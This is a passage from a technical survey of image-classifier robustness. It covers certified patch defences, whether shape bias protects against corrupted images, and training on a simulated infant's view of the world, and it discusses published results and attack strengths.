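PatchGuard uses a BagNet with 17-pixel windows. For each category, it sets negative evidence to zero, finds the block of windows with the most evidence and removes it. If an attacker concentrates evidence for "dog" inside the patch, PatchGuard removes that evidence. Xiang and colleagues prove that, after this removal, a wrong category's score can't exceed the evidence for it outside the patch. The correct category may lose both the windows that the patch touches and its own strongest remaining block, so PatchGuard certifies an image only if the correct category still wins after both losses.

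| Images | Share covered by the patch | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet categories) | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

On ImageNet, PatchGuard's ordinary accuracy is more than 20 points below that of a standard ResNet-50. Most of this loss comes from the small windows, since a BagNet with 17-pixel windows is about 18 points behind even without a defence. The loss is much smaller with ten categories, because small fragments are usually enough to tell them apart. Images without a certificate may still be classified correctly under attack, because the proof is based on worst-case assumptions. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

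Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, trained BagCert, a BagNet-like model, to have large leads. Each of its windows scores each category either 0 or 1. The simplest certificate requires a lead of twice the number of affected windows, as in the example above. They also used a more precise certificate, which checks for each possible patch position whether the other windows would still outvote the affected ones.

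For example, suppose "cat" leads by 60 points over 676 windows, less than the 72 the simple rule requires. If the windows affected by a patch contribute at most 20 points of that lead, wherever the patch is placed, the remaining windows still give "cat" a lead of at least 40. "Cat" would then win by at least 4 even if all 36 affected windows switched to "dog".

With 17-pixel windows and a 32-pixel patch, the more precise rule increased BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9%. That is below PatchGuard's 26.0%, but BagCert did better on CIFAR-10, with 86% ordinary and 60% certified accuracy. It could certify 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds. Its certified accuracy stayed at 40% or more for every shape of 24-pixel rectangle tested, whereas long, thin patches reduced certified accuracy almost to zero for a rival method that divides images into columns.

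### Certificates for models that use the whole image

*PatchCleanser* (2021) later removed the need for small windows. It works with any image classifier by covering parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the right answer on the clean image under every pair of masks, no patch can defeat the procedure. With 36 masks, checking each mask alone and every pair takes 36 + 630 = 666 runs of the classifier per image.

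This makes the defence depend on recognising partly hidden objects rather than on small windows. *CertMask* (2025), a newer masking defence, fine-tunes its classifiers on images with squares blanked out for this reason. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two networks. After training with masks, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The experiment used digital patches and was limited to 2,000 test images, partly because each image needed 666 runs.

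Other designs combine the two approaches. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to balance certified robustness, ordinary accuracy and computing time. Its vision transformer begins with layers that use small regions and then switches to layers that use larger ones. *MRCert* (2026) explains that changing where this switch happens trades computing time against robustness.

A system can certify more images if it offers a weaker guarantee. Certified detection guarantees only that a patch cannot change a correct answer without setting off an alarm, whereas the defences above guarantee that the system will recover the correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method, HiCert, certified correct answers on 70.1% of ImageNet images with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet, for patches covering 2% of the image. The best earlier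 method reached 64.9% and 57.8%. Making such a system more sensitive increases the number of certificates but also the number of false alarms, and someone still has to decide how to respond to an alarm.

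## Whether reliance on shape protects against changed images

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that people recognise objects well in noisy and distorted pictures because they rely on shape, which noise and distortion disturb less than texture. They expected a network that learned to use shape to cope better too, and the one they trained did. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) still cites a link between high shape bias and robustness to unfamiliar data, but experiments that raised shape bias in other ways have mostly found no general benefit.

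### What each kind of reliance predicts

For some kinds of image change, other cues are safer than shape. The table shows the expected loss of accuracy for a network that uses only one cue from the object.

| Change | Texture | Local shape | Global shape | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | large | moderate | small | small while the parts are recognisable |
| Blur | large | large for small details | small | small while the parts are recognisable |
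| Restyling, such as a painting of the object | large | small | small | small |
| New background | small | small | small if the outline still stands out | small |
| New viewpoint | small | moderate | large | large if the object turns in depth |

A cat seen from the front has a very different silhouette from a cat seen from the side, but its fur looks much the same, so texture may be the best of the four cues for new viewpoints. A new background does not change any of the four cues on the object, so it mainly causes errors in networks that use the background, such as the grass behind a cow.

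These predictions assume that a network fails because the change to the image removes the cue it uses. But a network may also fail because it was never trained on noisy images, whichever cue it uses. Most of the experiments also measure shape bias, which shows whether a network favors shape over other cues, not how much it relies on shape.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. This replaces an animal's fur with brushstrokes unrelated to its category, but mostly preserves the larger contours. Small patches of the repainted images carry much less information about the category. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the correct label in its top five for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones, even after training on them. With 33-pixel patches, it reached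 49% on repainted images, so local shapes still helped.

They trained ResNet-50 on photographs, on repainted images, on both together, and on both followed by more training on photographs alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich's test then gave each network an error score for every corruption c:

error score = 100 × Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s)

Here E(c, s) is the network's error rate at strength s. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. The table averages the published scores by type of corruption. "Digital" covers changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. The shape biases of the two networks with mixed training come from Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

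| Training images | Shape bias | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22% | 81 | 80 | 69 | 77 | 76.7 |
| Repainted only | 81% | 72 | 86 | 73 | 77 | 77.3 |
| Both | about 33% | 67 | 75 | 65 | 69 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | about 20% | 77 | 78 | 67 | 74 | 73.8 |

Training on both kinds of image helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions. But the network with by far the highest shape bias did no better overall than the ordinary one, and the network that finished on photographs kept some of the benefit after its shape bias had returned to normal. Results were similar for object detection, which means finding objects and drawing boxes around them. Training on repainted images alone left the detection score unchanged at about 71, while the network that finished on photographs reached 75.

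On Gavrikov and Keuper's figures for 19 corruptions, the repainted-only network kept 66% of its accuracy on undamaged photographs, while the ordinary network kept 54%. But the repainted-only network classified just 60% of undamaged photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Comparing the share of accuracy kept favors a weak network, because the undamaged pictures it gets right are probably the easier ones.

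The results for each type of change only partly fit the predictions. The network trained only on repainted pictures made fewer errors on noisy pictures but more on blurred ones, even though outlines should be a more reliable cue than fur when a picture is blurred. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. Its score for brightened pictures also worsened, from 57 to 79, although brightening does not move outlines.

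Repainting images raises shape bias, but it also exposes the network to many colours, contrasts and fine patterns, which could directly teach it to tolerate noise. Training on both the original and repainted images also doubles the number of images. Shape bias and robustness could therefore rise together without either affecting the other. Testing this required raising shape bias without the variety of styles.

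### Training on edge maps

Mummadi and colleagues used 20 ImageNet categories, including tabby cats, teapots and trolley buses, with 25,784 training images and 1,000 test images. An edge-detecting network turned each training photograph into a black-and-white edge map, which shows contours but no surface texture. They also repainted the edge maps and blended the repainted versions in equal parts with photographs.

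Each network was an 18-layer ResNet trained first on one of these sets and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so the comparison is between networks of similar ability. The middle columns show the number of answers of each type on 100 cue-conflict images, and the last column shows average accuracy over 15 corruptions at five strengths.

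| Training images besides photographs | Names the shape | Names the texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on repainted photographs, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly below the ordinary network's. Blending natural texture back in gave the best accuracy and far fewer shape answers. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is −0.04. The four networks whose training included repainting averaged 75% accuracy on those images, and the other two averaged 63%.

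Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs from the same set improved robustness nearly as much as using the styles of paintings.

With the edge maps, accuracy rose from 61% to 68% on speckle noise and from 43% to 44% on Gaussian blur, but fell from 67% to 61% on frost and from 79% to 71% on pixelation. Pixelation makes smooth contours jagged and frost adds extra contours, so both could mislead a network that depends on edges.

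The finding also holds with more than 20 categories and in other architectures. With 200 categories, adding edge maps to training on repainted photographs increased the shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52% to 48%. More shape answers also came with lower accuracy on corrupted images in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. However, training on edge maps alone did not always produce more shape answers than training on repainted photographs. MobileNetV2 named the shape in 160 of 400 images after training on edge maps and in 189 after training on repainted photographs.

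These results refute the claim that anything that raises shape bias also makes a network robust to corruptions. They are weaker evidence about global shape, because a network trained on edge maps could give more shape-based answers by relying on short contours, which frost easily breaks up.

Mummadi and colleagues doubled how often the ordinary network answered by shape by adjusting only its normalisation parameters. The same kind of adjustment with corrupted training images raised accuracy from 43% to 77% on blurred images and from 67% to 81% on frosted ones. The network was trained on the same kinds of damage it was tested on, so this is no defence against unforeseen damage. But it suggests that the original network already had features that survive blur.

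### Comparing many ways of training

Researchers who study only one technique can mistake a side effect for a cause, so two groups compared many techniques. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained 40 ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet categories. One was trained only on the original images, and each of the others was also trained on copies altered in one of 39 ways, such as rotation, dimming, blur or simulated weather.

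The networks were tested on 17 sets of changed pictures. Five are restyled: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, painted versions and cue-conflict images. The other 12 have noise, blur or other digital damage. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the restyled sets and worse on the damaged ones.

Part of the measured benefit of shape bias for restyled pictures comes from an overlap between the two measures. One of the five restyled sets is the cue-conflict set, which is also used to measure shape bias and treats the shape as the correct answer. The opposite trend for damaged pictures doesn't have this problem. Golpayegani and colleagues drew both trends as curves through scattered points and gave no correlations, so it is hard to tell how strong either trend is.

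Several alterations helped with both groups of pictures, and they mostly changed an object's position or proportions.

| Altered copies | Undamaged photographs | Damaged sets | Restyled sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| Warped on a grid | 94.9% | 48.7% | 29.3% |
| Rotated | 93.8% | 46.3% | 30.7% |
| Shifted sideways | 92.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |
| Zoomed in | 91.0% | 47.2% | 31.7% |

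Shifting a picture of a cat sideways leaves both its fur and its outline intact, so these gains are hard to explain as a move from relying on texture to relying on shape. The altered copies also doubled the training set, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The accuracies on undamaged photographs are even less certain. Each matches a whole number divided by 256, the batch size, so they may be based on only 256 pictures, which would give each a margin of error of three or four points.

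Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 networks that differed only in training. All were unmodified ResNet-50s trained without images from outside ImageNet. The shared architecture matters because a better architecture could raise both shape bias and robustness. The table shows seven of the networks. "Renditions" are cartoons, paintings, toys and similar versions of ImageNet objects. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

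| Training | Shape bias | Undamaged | 19 corruptions | Renditions | Slight attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| Modern PyTorch recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 39.9% |
| PixMix, which mixes in complex patterns | 26% | 78.1% | 53.0% | 40.3% | 23.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, which combine many distortions | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
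| Added noise | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 36.6% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training, 8 steps | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
| Repainted images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 12.3% |

Two networks with almost the same shape bias, 51% and 52%, differ by 15 points on corrupted images. The modern recipe scored 9 points higher than standard training, although its shape bias was slightly lower. The two networks with the highest shape bias did worse than the standard one on corrupted images, and they have the highest and lowest values in the last column.

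Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on undamaged images, which was the clearest pattern across all 48 networks. Among the 33 networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on renditions, sketches and repainted images, and with nothing else. This agrees with Golpayegani and colleagues, and with the prediction that restyling mostly harms texture. The 15 adversarially trained networks instead did best on restyled images and under attack when their shape bias was near 50%.

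Fine detail was also less harmful than the usual argument suggests. Networks that could recognise a few images from their finest detail alone tended to do better on every group of tests except the attack. But even the best of these networks recognised only about 9% of images this way, so the result does not justify recommending reliance on fine detail.

Three of the 48 networks complicate Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion that the variety of styles accounts for all of the gain in robustness. Yingwei Li and colleagues trained them in 2021 on images that combined the shape of one training photograph with the texture of another. One network learned to give the label of the shape, one the label of the texture, and one a mixture of the two. Their accuracies on the 19 corruptions were 47.6%, 41.8% and 48.3%, compared with 41.1% for standard training. If seeing many styles were enough, the network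 trained on texture labels should have gained more than 0.7 points.

Style determined that network's labels, though, so it was trained to use style. The comparison therefore shows that restyled images help when training on the labels keeps a network from depending on style alone. It doesn't show that more use of shape is always better, since the network with mixed labels did slightly better on corruptions than the one with shape labels, despite a slightly lower shape bias (26% against 28%).

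### Learning from an event camera

*The Shape of Events* (2026) tests a different way of raising shape bias. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures edges more reliably than surfaces. The experimenters started with a 34-layer ResNet trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. They then trained a second ResNet on the original photographs, both to give the correct labels and to match the first network's probabilities for the same picture.

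The second network named the shape in cue-conflict images much more often than an ordinary network did, but lost more accuracy when the experimenters shuffled pieces of a photograph. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7% on undamaged photographs and rose from 62.4% to 64.6% on greyscale versions. The second network also lost much less accuracy when the experimenters rotated all the hues in a picture.

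It resisted fine-grained noise better and kept a larger share of its accuracy under heavy JPEG compression, but a smaller share under heavy pixelation. Mummadi and colleagues' edge-trained network also did worse on pixelated pictures, which suggests that relying on edges makes a network more vulnerable to pixelation, however it learned to use them.

Learning from a second network can help, whatever that network was trained on. The study therefore included comparison networks whose teachers had been trained on colour, greyscale or black-and-white pictures. The network taught from event-camera recordings did better than these under adversarial changes of up to 1 step out of 255. The study did not test larger changes or a stronger set of attacks.

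Interventions that vary one ingredient at a time would give clearer answers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks with seven combinations of limited sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour to imitate how infants' vision matures. Limiting contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias as much as limiting all three. If the protection comes from shape bias, limiting contrast sensitivity alone should also bring the full gain in robustness to noise and blur.

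### Letters in different arrangements

The best case for a causal link concerns the arrangement of parts. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) built patterns from handwritten letters to vary the parts and their arrangement separately. Categories differed only in their letters in the local task, and only in how the letters were arranged in the configural task.

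Each task had 24 categories. The networks trained on between 4 and 20 of them and were then tested on four new ones. In each trial, a network received one example from each new category, plus another pattern from one of those categories that had been rotated or shrunk. It matched this pattern to the example with the closest internal representation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

With enough training categories, networks did well on both the local and configural tasks. The robustness of arrangement to rotation and scale was, in the article's words, "comparable to that of local features". But when the patterns contained unfamiliar letters, accuracy on the local task dropped sharply, though it stayed above chance, while accuracy on the configural task hardly changed.

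That difference partly follows from the design. Letters are the only useful information in the local task and irrelevant in the configural one, so replacing them should hurt only the local task. The result is still informative because the networks could have memorised how particular letters combine, but they learned arrangement in a form that carries over to new parts. However, L appears in both the familiar and unfamiliar lists of letters.

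In a third task, each category had both its own letters and its own arrangement, so either cue was enough to classify an image. When Jang and colleagues tested the trained networks on each cue separately, the networks did much better with arrangement. Units in early layers responded more to particular letters, and units in later layers more to arrangements. Networks with feedback connections behaved no differently from those without. A vision transformer already trained on ImageNet favoured arrangement more strongly than a ResNet did.

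This is better causal evidence than a correlation between shape bias and robustness, because the experimenters controlled which cue was available. It also goes against the idea that networks always prefer local features.

### From letters to photographs

Rotation and scaling are unusually kind to arrangement. Suppose the parts of a pattern lie at positions pᵢ, and someone rotates the picture by R, scales it by s and shifts it by t:

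pᵢ′ = sRpᵢ + t

The distance between any two parts is then multiplied by the same number:

|pᵢ′ − pⱼ′| = s|pᵢ − pⱼ|

The change keeps every ratio of distances the same, so a network that used these ratios would not be affected. A real change of viewpoint, however, turns the object in depth. If a flat pattern turns by 60° about a vertical axis, its horizontal distances halve and its vertical ones stay the same, so the ratios between them change. Some parts of a solid object also disappear from view. The arrangement of a cat's legs also changes as it walks, even from a fixed viewpoint.

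The two cues were about equally good guides to the category in the letter patterns, but small patches are usually enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn arrangement, even if arrangement would work better on unfamiliar pictures.

Faces are the natural images most like the letter task, and Jang and colleagues report that their results also held for photographs of faces. They also cite Elinor McKone's finding that people's configural processing of faces stays consistent across views, while recognition from separate parts depends on the view. Strehle and colleagues tested face networks only on frontal photographs, so they did not test whether sensitivity to spacing helps when a face turns.

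For other objects, the evidence is weaker, since the correlations between the Configural Shape Score and robustness don't show that one causes the other. Either way, new backgrounds may need a separate remedy. A network can use a bird's whole silhouette and still be more likely to call it a duck because there is water behind it. Hermann and colleagues reduced that kind of error by changing only the background.

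## Whether newer architectures and training methods close the gap

Much of the evidence that networks neglect overall form comes from ResNet-50, introduced in 2015, and other convolutional networks of that decade. Engineers have since changed how networks combine distant parts of an image, the data they train on, and the training objective. Several of these changes greatly increase shape bias, but fewer make a network better at using the arrangement of parts, and high shape bias has often been a poor predictor of that improvement.

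### Attention and larger training sets

Attention helps a vision transformer compare distant parts of an object, but the comparison doesn't improve accuracy if a patch of fur is already enough to predict the right label. That may be why a ViT-B/16 trained on labels scored only slightly above ResNet-50 on the Configural Shape Score.

Transformers also differ from convolutional networks in how they represent texture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared one convolutional network with three vision transformers on artificial textures that three algorithms generated from the same source images. The transformers' internal representations predicted how well people recognised the textures better than the convolutional network's did. If a transformer's answers resemble people's more closely than a convolutional network's do, some of the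 resemblance may therefore come from how it represents texture.

A larger training set contains more cats in odd poses, poor light and unusual styles, so a network that recognizes cats by their fur alone will make more errors during training. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters on about four billion images. The model reached a shape bias of 87%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50.

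Scale also seems to help with broken outlines. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, gave 50 people and 1,038 networks fragmented black-and-white versions of objects from 12 everyday categories. Recognising these requires joining separate fragments into a contour, which is hard to do from small patches. People did well even with few fragments, but most networks were barely better than guessing. Only networks trained on roughly five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Those networks also tend to be large and to have learned from captions as well as images, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

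Even good recent networks can fall far short of human performance on cue-conflict images. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five top-performing networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27% when the images had no shading, a shape bias of about 56%. Their correct answers for both cues totaled 62%, less than the 87% that people scored for shape alone, though the tests differed because people knew which cue to name.

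The gap was smaller when the images included shading and shadows that conveyed depth. However, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* suggests that people and networks used these cues differently. The cues helped people mainly with objects seen from unusual angles, and helped networks most with objects seen from usual angles. The researchers argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern.

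Different training may help close the gap. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views and information about camera movement match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. Surface pattern alone is a poor guide to how an object will look from the next position, so this training favors representing the object's structure. The result doesn't establish that the same network would use that structure to classify objects.

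Training without labels could favour global form for a similar reason. DINOv2, which learns by matching small crops to larger ones, may need to learn how a part, such as a cat's ear, relates to the whole animal. Its good Configural Shape Score fits this idea, but the score could also come from its training set, which was much larger than ImageNet. Removing labels is not enough on its own, since SimCLR, which also uses no labels, did little for shape bias beyond the effect of its image alterations.

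### Training with language

CLIP and SigLIP learn from web captions that use the word "cat" for photographs, cartoons, logos and toys, which share a form but differ in texture. Captions also mention relations, such as a cat sitting under a table, but a network can usually pick the right caption by detecting the cat and the table without their arrangement. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed in 2023 that several models of this kind were poor at telling such relations apart and often behaved as if a caption were an unordered bag of words.

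SigLIP nevertheless had one of the best Configural Shape Scores. These results are compatible. A network may learn how a wolf's legs and head fit together, because that helps it recognise wolves, without learning how the wolf relates to its surroundings.

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network to a language model that answers questions in words, so users can ask it to rely on a particular cue, such as shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that vision-language models tended to answer by shape more often than their image networks did alone. Prompts could change the balance, but they often steered models towards texture more effectively than towards shape. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, reported shape biases from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, well below the human score of 96%.

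In most such models, the image network processes the picture without access to the question, so a prompt can only affect which information the language model uses from the network's output. The results therefore suggest that the image networks pass on information about both cues, and that a low shape bias partly reflects how the question was asked. They also give little reason to expect a prompt to prevent adversarial examples, because an attack alters the image network's output before the prompt can affect the answer.

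### Classifying with an image generator

An ordinary classifier needs to learn only enough to separate its categories, and fur may be enough to identify a cat. An image generator has to produce the whole cat, so its training also rewards learning a plausible outline and where the legs belong.

A diffusion model can also work as a classifier. A program adds noise ε to the picture and asks the model to estimate that noise, once for each candidate label c. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

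chosen label = the c that minimises the average of |ε − ε̂(noisy picture, c)|²

Here ε̂ is the model's estimate. If the label "cat" helps the model separate the noise from the picture more than "elephant" does, the answer is "cat".

Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos tested this method in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2024). Google's image generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human score, and its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image was close to people's. They also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. Training on noise may therefore account for much of Imagen's score, because heavy noise hides textures such as fur before it hides outlines.

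Alexander Li and colleagues argued in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) that the benefit goes beyond shape. Because a generative classifier has to model every feature of an image, it is less likely to depend on one that only happens to occur with the label. Their generative classifiers did very well on five standard tests of distribution shift, which covered both images and text. But with 1,000 labels and 100 noisy copies of the image for each, classifying a single image takes 100,000 runs of the network.

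### Recurrence and feedback

Most image networks are feed-forward, meaning information passes through the layers once, from first to last. In a recurrent network, later layers can also send signals back to earlier ones. If the later layers initially detect a whole cat, their signals could strengthen the earlier layers' response to a faint contour where its back should be. The brain has many such feedback connections, which are a popular explanation of how people join fragments into an outline.

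Feed-forward networks can learn to do this too. Doshi (2025) found that ordinary convolutional networks trained to recognise objects don't integrate contours in a human-like way, but can learn to with further training on contours. Receptive fields that grew gradually from layer to layer and training on gentle curves both mattered. This agrees with the earlier experiment on letter patterns, in which feedback connections made no difference to how networks used arrangement.

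Recurrence can't be strictly necessary for a task that takes a fixed number of steps. If a recurrent network runs for ten steps, a feed-forward network with a separate layer for each step can carry out the same calculation. Recurrence might still make the calculation easier to learn, or let a network spend longer on a difficult image.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborns see a blurred, pale world with little contrast, and their vision takes years to reach adult levels. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that improve in the same order. They based the idea partly on children who had cataracts removed in infancy, some of whom have lasting trouble recognising configurations. Lu and colleagues suggest that these children missed part of the normal slow development.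 But the children also had hardly any patterned vision in their first months, so their difficulties aren't clear evidence that early blur is useful.

The researchers combined dozens of studies of human vision from birth to age 25 into three curves, and a program alters each training image according to the network's simulated age:

1. It blurs the image. If the image is w pixels wide and the viewer's acuity is x, where 1 is normal adult vision, the blur has a width of σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x). For a 224-pixel image, this is about 9 pixels for a newborn with 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for an adult.
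2. It removes weak contrast. The program splits the image into wave patterns of different fineness and deletes every pattern whose strength falls below a threshold.
3. It reduces colour by mixing the image with a greyscale copy. At a colour sensitivity S, the result is (1 − S) × greyscale + S × colour.

The contrast threshold at age t, in months, is

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity, which runs from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001 and C = 0, the program deletes every pattern weaker than one ten-thousandth of the strongest. The grain of an animal's fur consists mostly of such weak patterns, while the boundary between a dark cat and a bright wall produces strong ones. The threshold doesn't separate texture from shape perfectly,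 since a zebra's regular stripes also produce strong patterns and may survive.

Lu and colleagues searched over the settings of the developmental visual diet (DVD) and chose three versions. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape, and DVD-B is a compromise. The models in the table are ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

| Training | Simulated months per pass through the data | Shape bias | Accuracy |
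|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 34% | 63.0% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 70% | 65.0% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 83% | about 58.7% |

DVD-S, which ages by one month per pass and loses more accuracy, reached a shape bias of 90%, within the study's human range of 88% to 97%. It reached 94% on a smaller set of images. DVD-B also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including AlexNet and two vision transformers.

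DVD-P is perhaps the most interesting version, because it doubled shape bias while slightly improving accuracy. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments with cropping and distortion, however, every large increase in shape bias came with lower accuracy on ImageNet. The difference may come from the datasets, since ecoset has broad everyday categories instead of ImageNet's more than a hundred dog breeds.

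The shape bias scores share the weaknesses of the cue-conflict test that produces them. Kim and colleagues add that the test's 16 categories were originally used to measure tolerance of degraded images, and that many of them are therefore large, rigid objects with clear silhouettes. The metal surface of a car or boat does little to identify it. Such a test may be unusually easy for a network trained on degraded images to answer by shape.

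### What the order and the contrast limits contribute

To test whether the order of the blurred and faded images mattered, or only their variety, Lu and colleagues trained a control network with the same values for blur, contrast and colour, but shuffled in time. From a simulated age of about 20 months, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias, averaged over three training runs of each kind.

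This is good evidence that order matters for shape bias. The early images contain little fine texture, so the network has to base its first features on coarser patterns. Later training adjusts those features rather than starting again. But the study compares the two orders only on cue-conflict answers, and doesn't report whether shuffling also reduced resistance to noise or attacks.

The researchers also trained separate networks with each combination of the three limits.

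| Limits during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur only | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast only | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast had by far the largest effect, which is surprising because most earlier work of this kind focused on blur. The paper describes contrast alone as matching the full combination when it explains its methods, but the two scores differ by 12 points. Each combination had only one training run, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

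Contrast limits were also the most useful single ingredient against image damage and adversarial changes, though the full combination did better. Blur and colour limits helped mainly against motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression. Blur training may have helped with blurred images simply because the network had been trained on similar ones.

Contrast limits may work much like the smoother filters that Chen and colleagues found after adversarial training. A network that has learned to do without weak patterns would give less weight to faint noise and small adversarial changes, and perhaps to texture. Its robustness and shape bias could therefore rise together without either causing the other. Measuring the Configural Shape Score of these networks would help show whether they had also learned to use the arrangement of features.

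On heavily damaged images, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network when the damage was noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when it was a fault such as pixelation or missing pixels. These are large gains for a method that changes only the training images and adds no computation when the finished network runs.

### How strong the attacks were

Developmental training also improved accuracy under three adversarial attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the strongest of them, repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping the total change to each pixel within a limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one such step, and the fast gradient method (FGM) does the same with a limit on the combined size of all the changes. At the highest strength tested, the scores were:

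| Attack | Ordinary training | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | 13% | 32% |
| PGD | 11% | 39% |

PGD could change pixel values by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness step out of 255. Most robustness tests allow 4 or 8 steps, or 16 to 31 times as much. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so saving the attacked image would round such a small change away.

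For comparison, the ResNet-50 trained with PyTorch's modern recipe in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection kept 39.9% accuracy under changes of up to half a step. The comparison is rough because the photographs and attacks were different, but it suggests that a model can score 39% under a quarter-step attack without human-like vision.

The kinds of attack used to test a model matter as well as their size. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many apparent defences relied on gradient masking, which hides the information an attack uses to choose its changes. As *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts, these defences looked robust until researchers used stronger attacks. ROCK's rule-checking step may also mask gradients.

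*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the usual precautions, which come from a checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Researchers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds, and check that each attack has run long enough to stop improving. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, meets some of these requirements. Two are improved versions of PGD, a third searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two categories, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs.

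Lu and colleagues did not report results with AutoAttack. Gradient masking is perhaps less likely here than with many defences, because the method alters only the training images and puts nothing between the attacker and the finished network. Testing with AutoAttack at changes of 4 steps would show how much of the advantage remains against an attack of ordinary strength.

The study also reports resistance to "black-box attacks", which normally means attacks by someone who can't see inside the network but can observe its answers. The attacks here were random Gaussian, uniform, and impulse noise, the last of which turns scattered pixels black or white. None of this noise was chosen to fool the network, so these are tests of common corruptions. The strongest setting for Gaussian noise was 100. If that number measures the combined size of all the changes, each value in a 224-by-224-pixel image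 would typically change by 66 steps out of 255, which is plainly visible.

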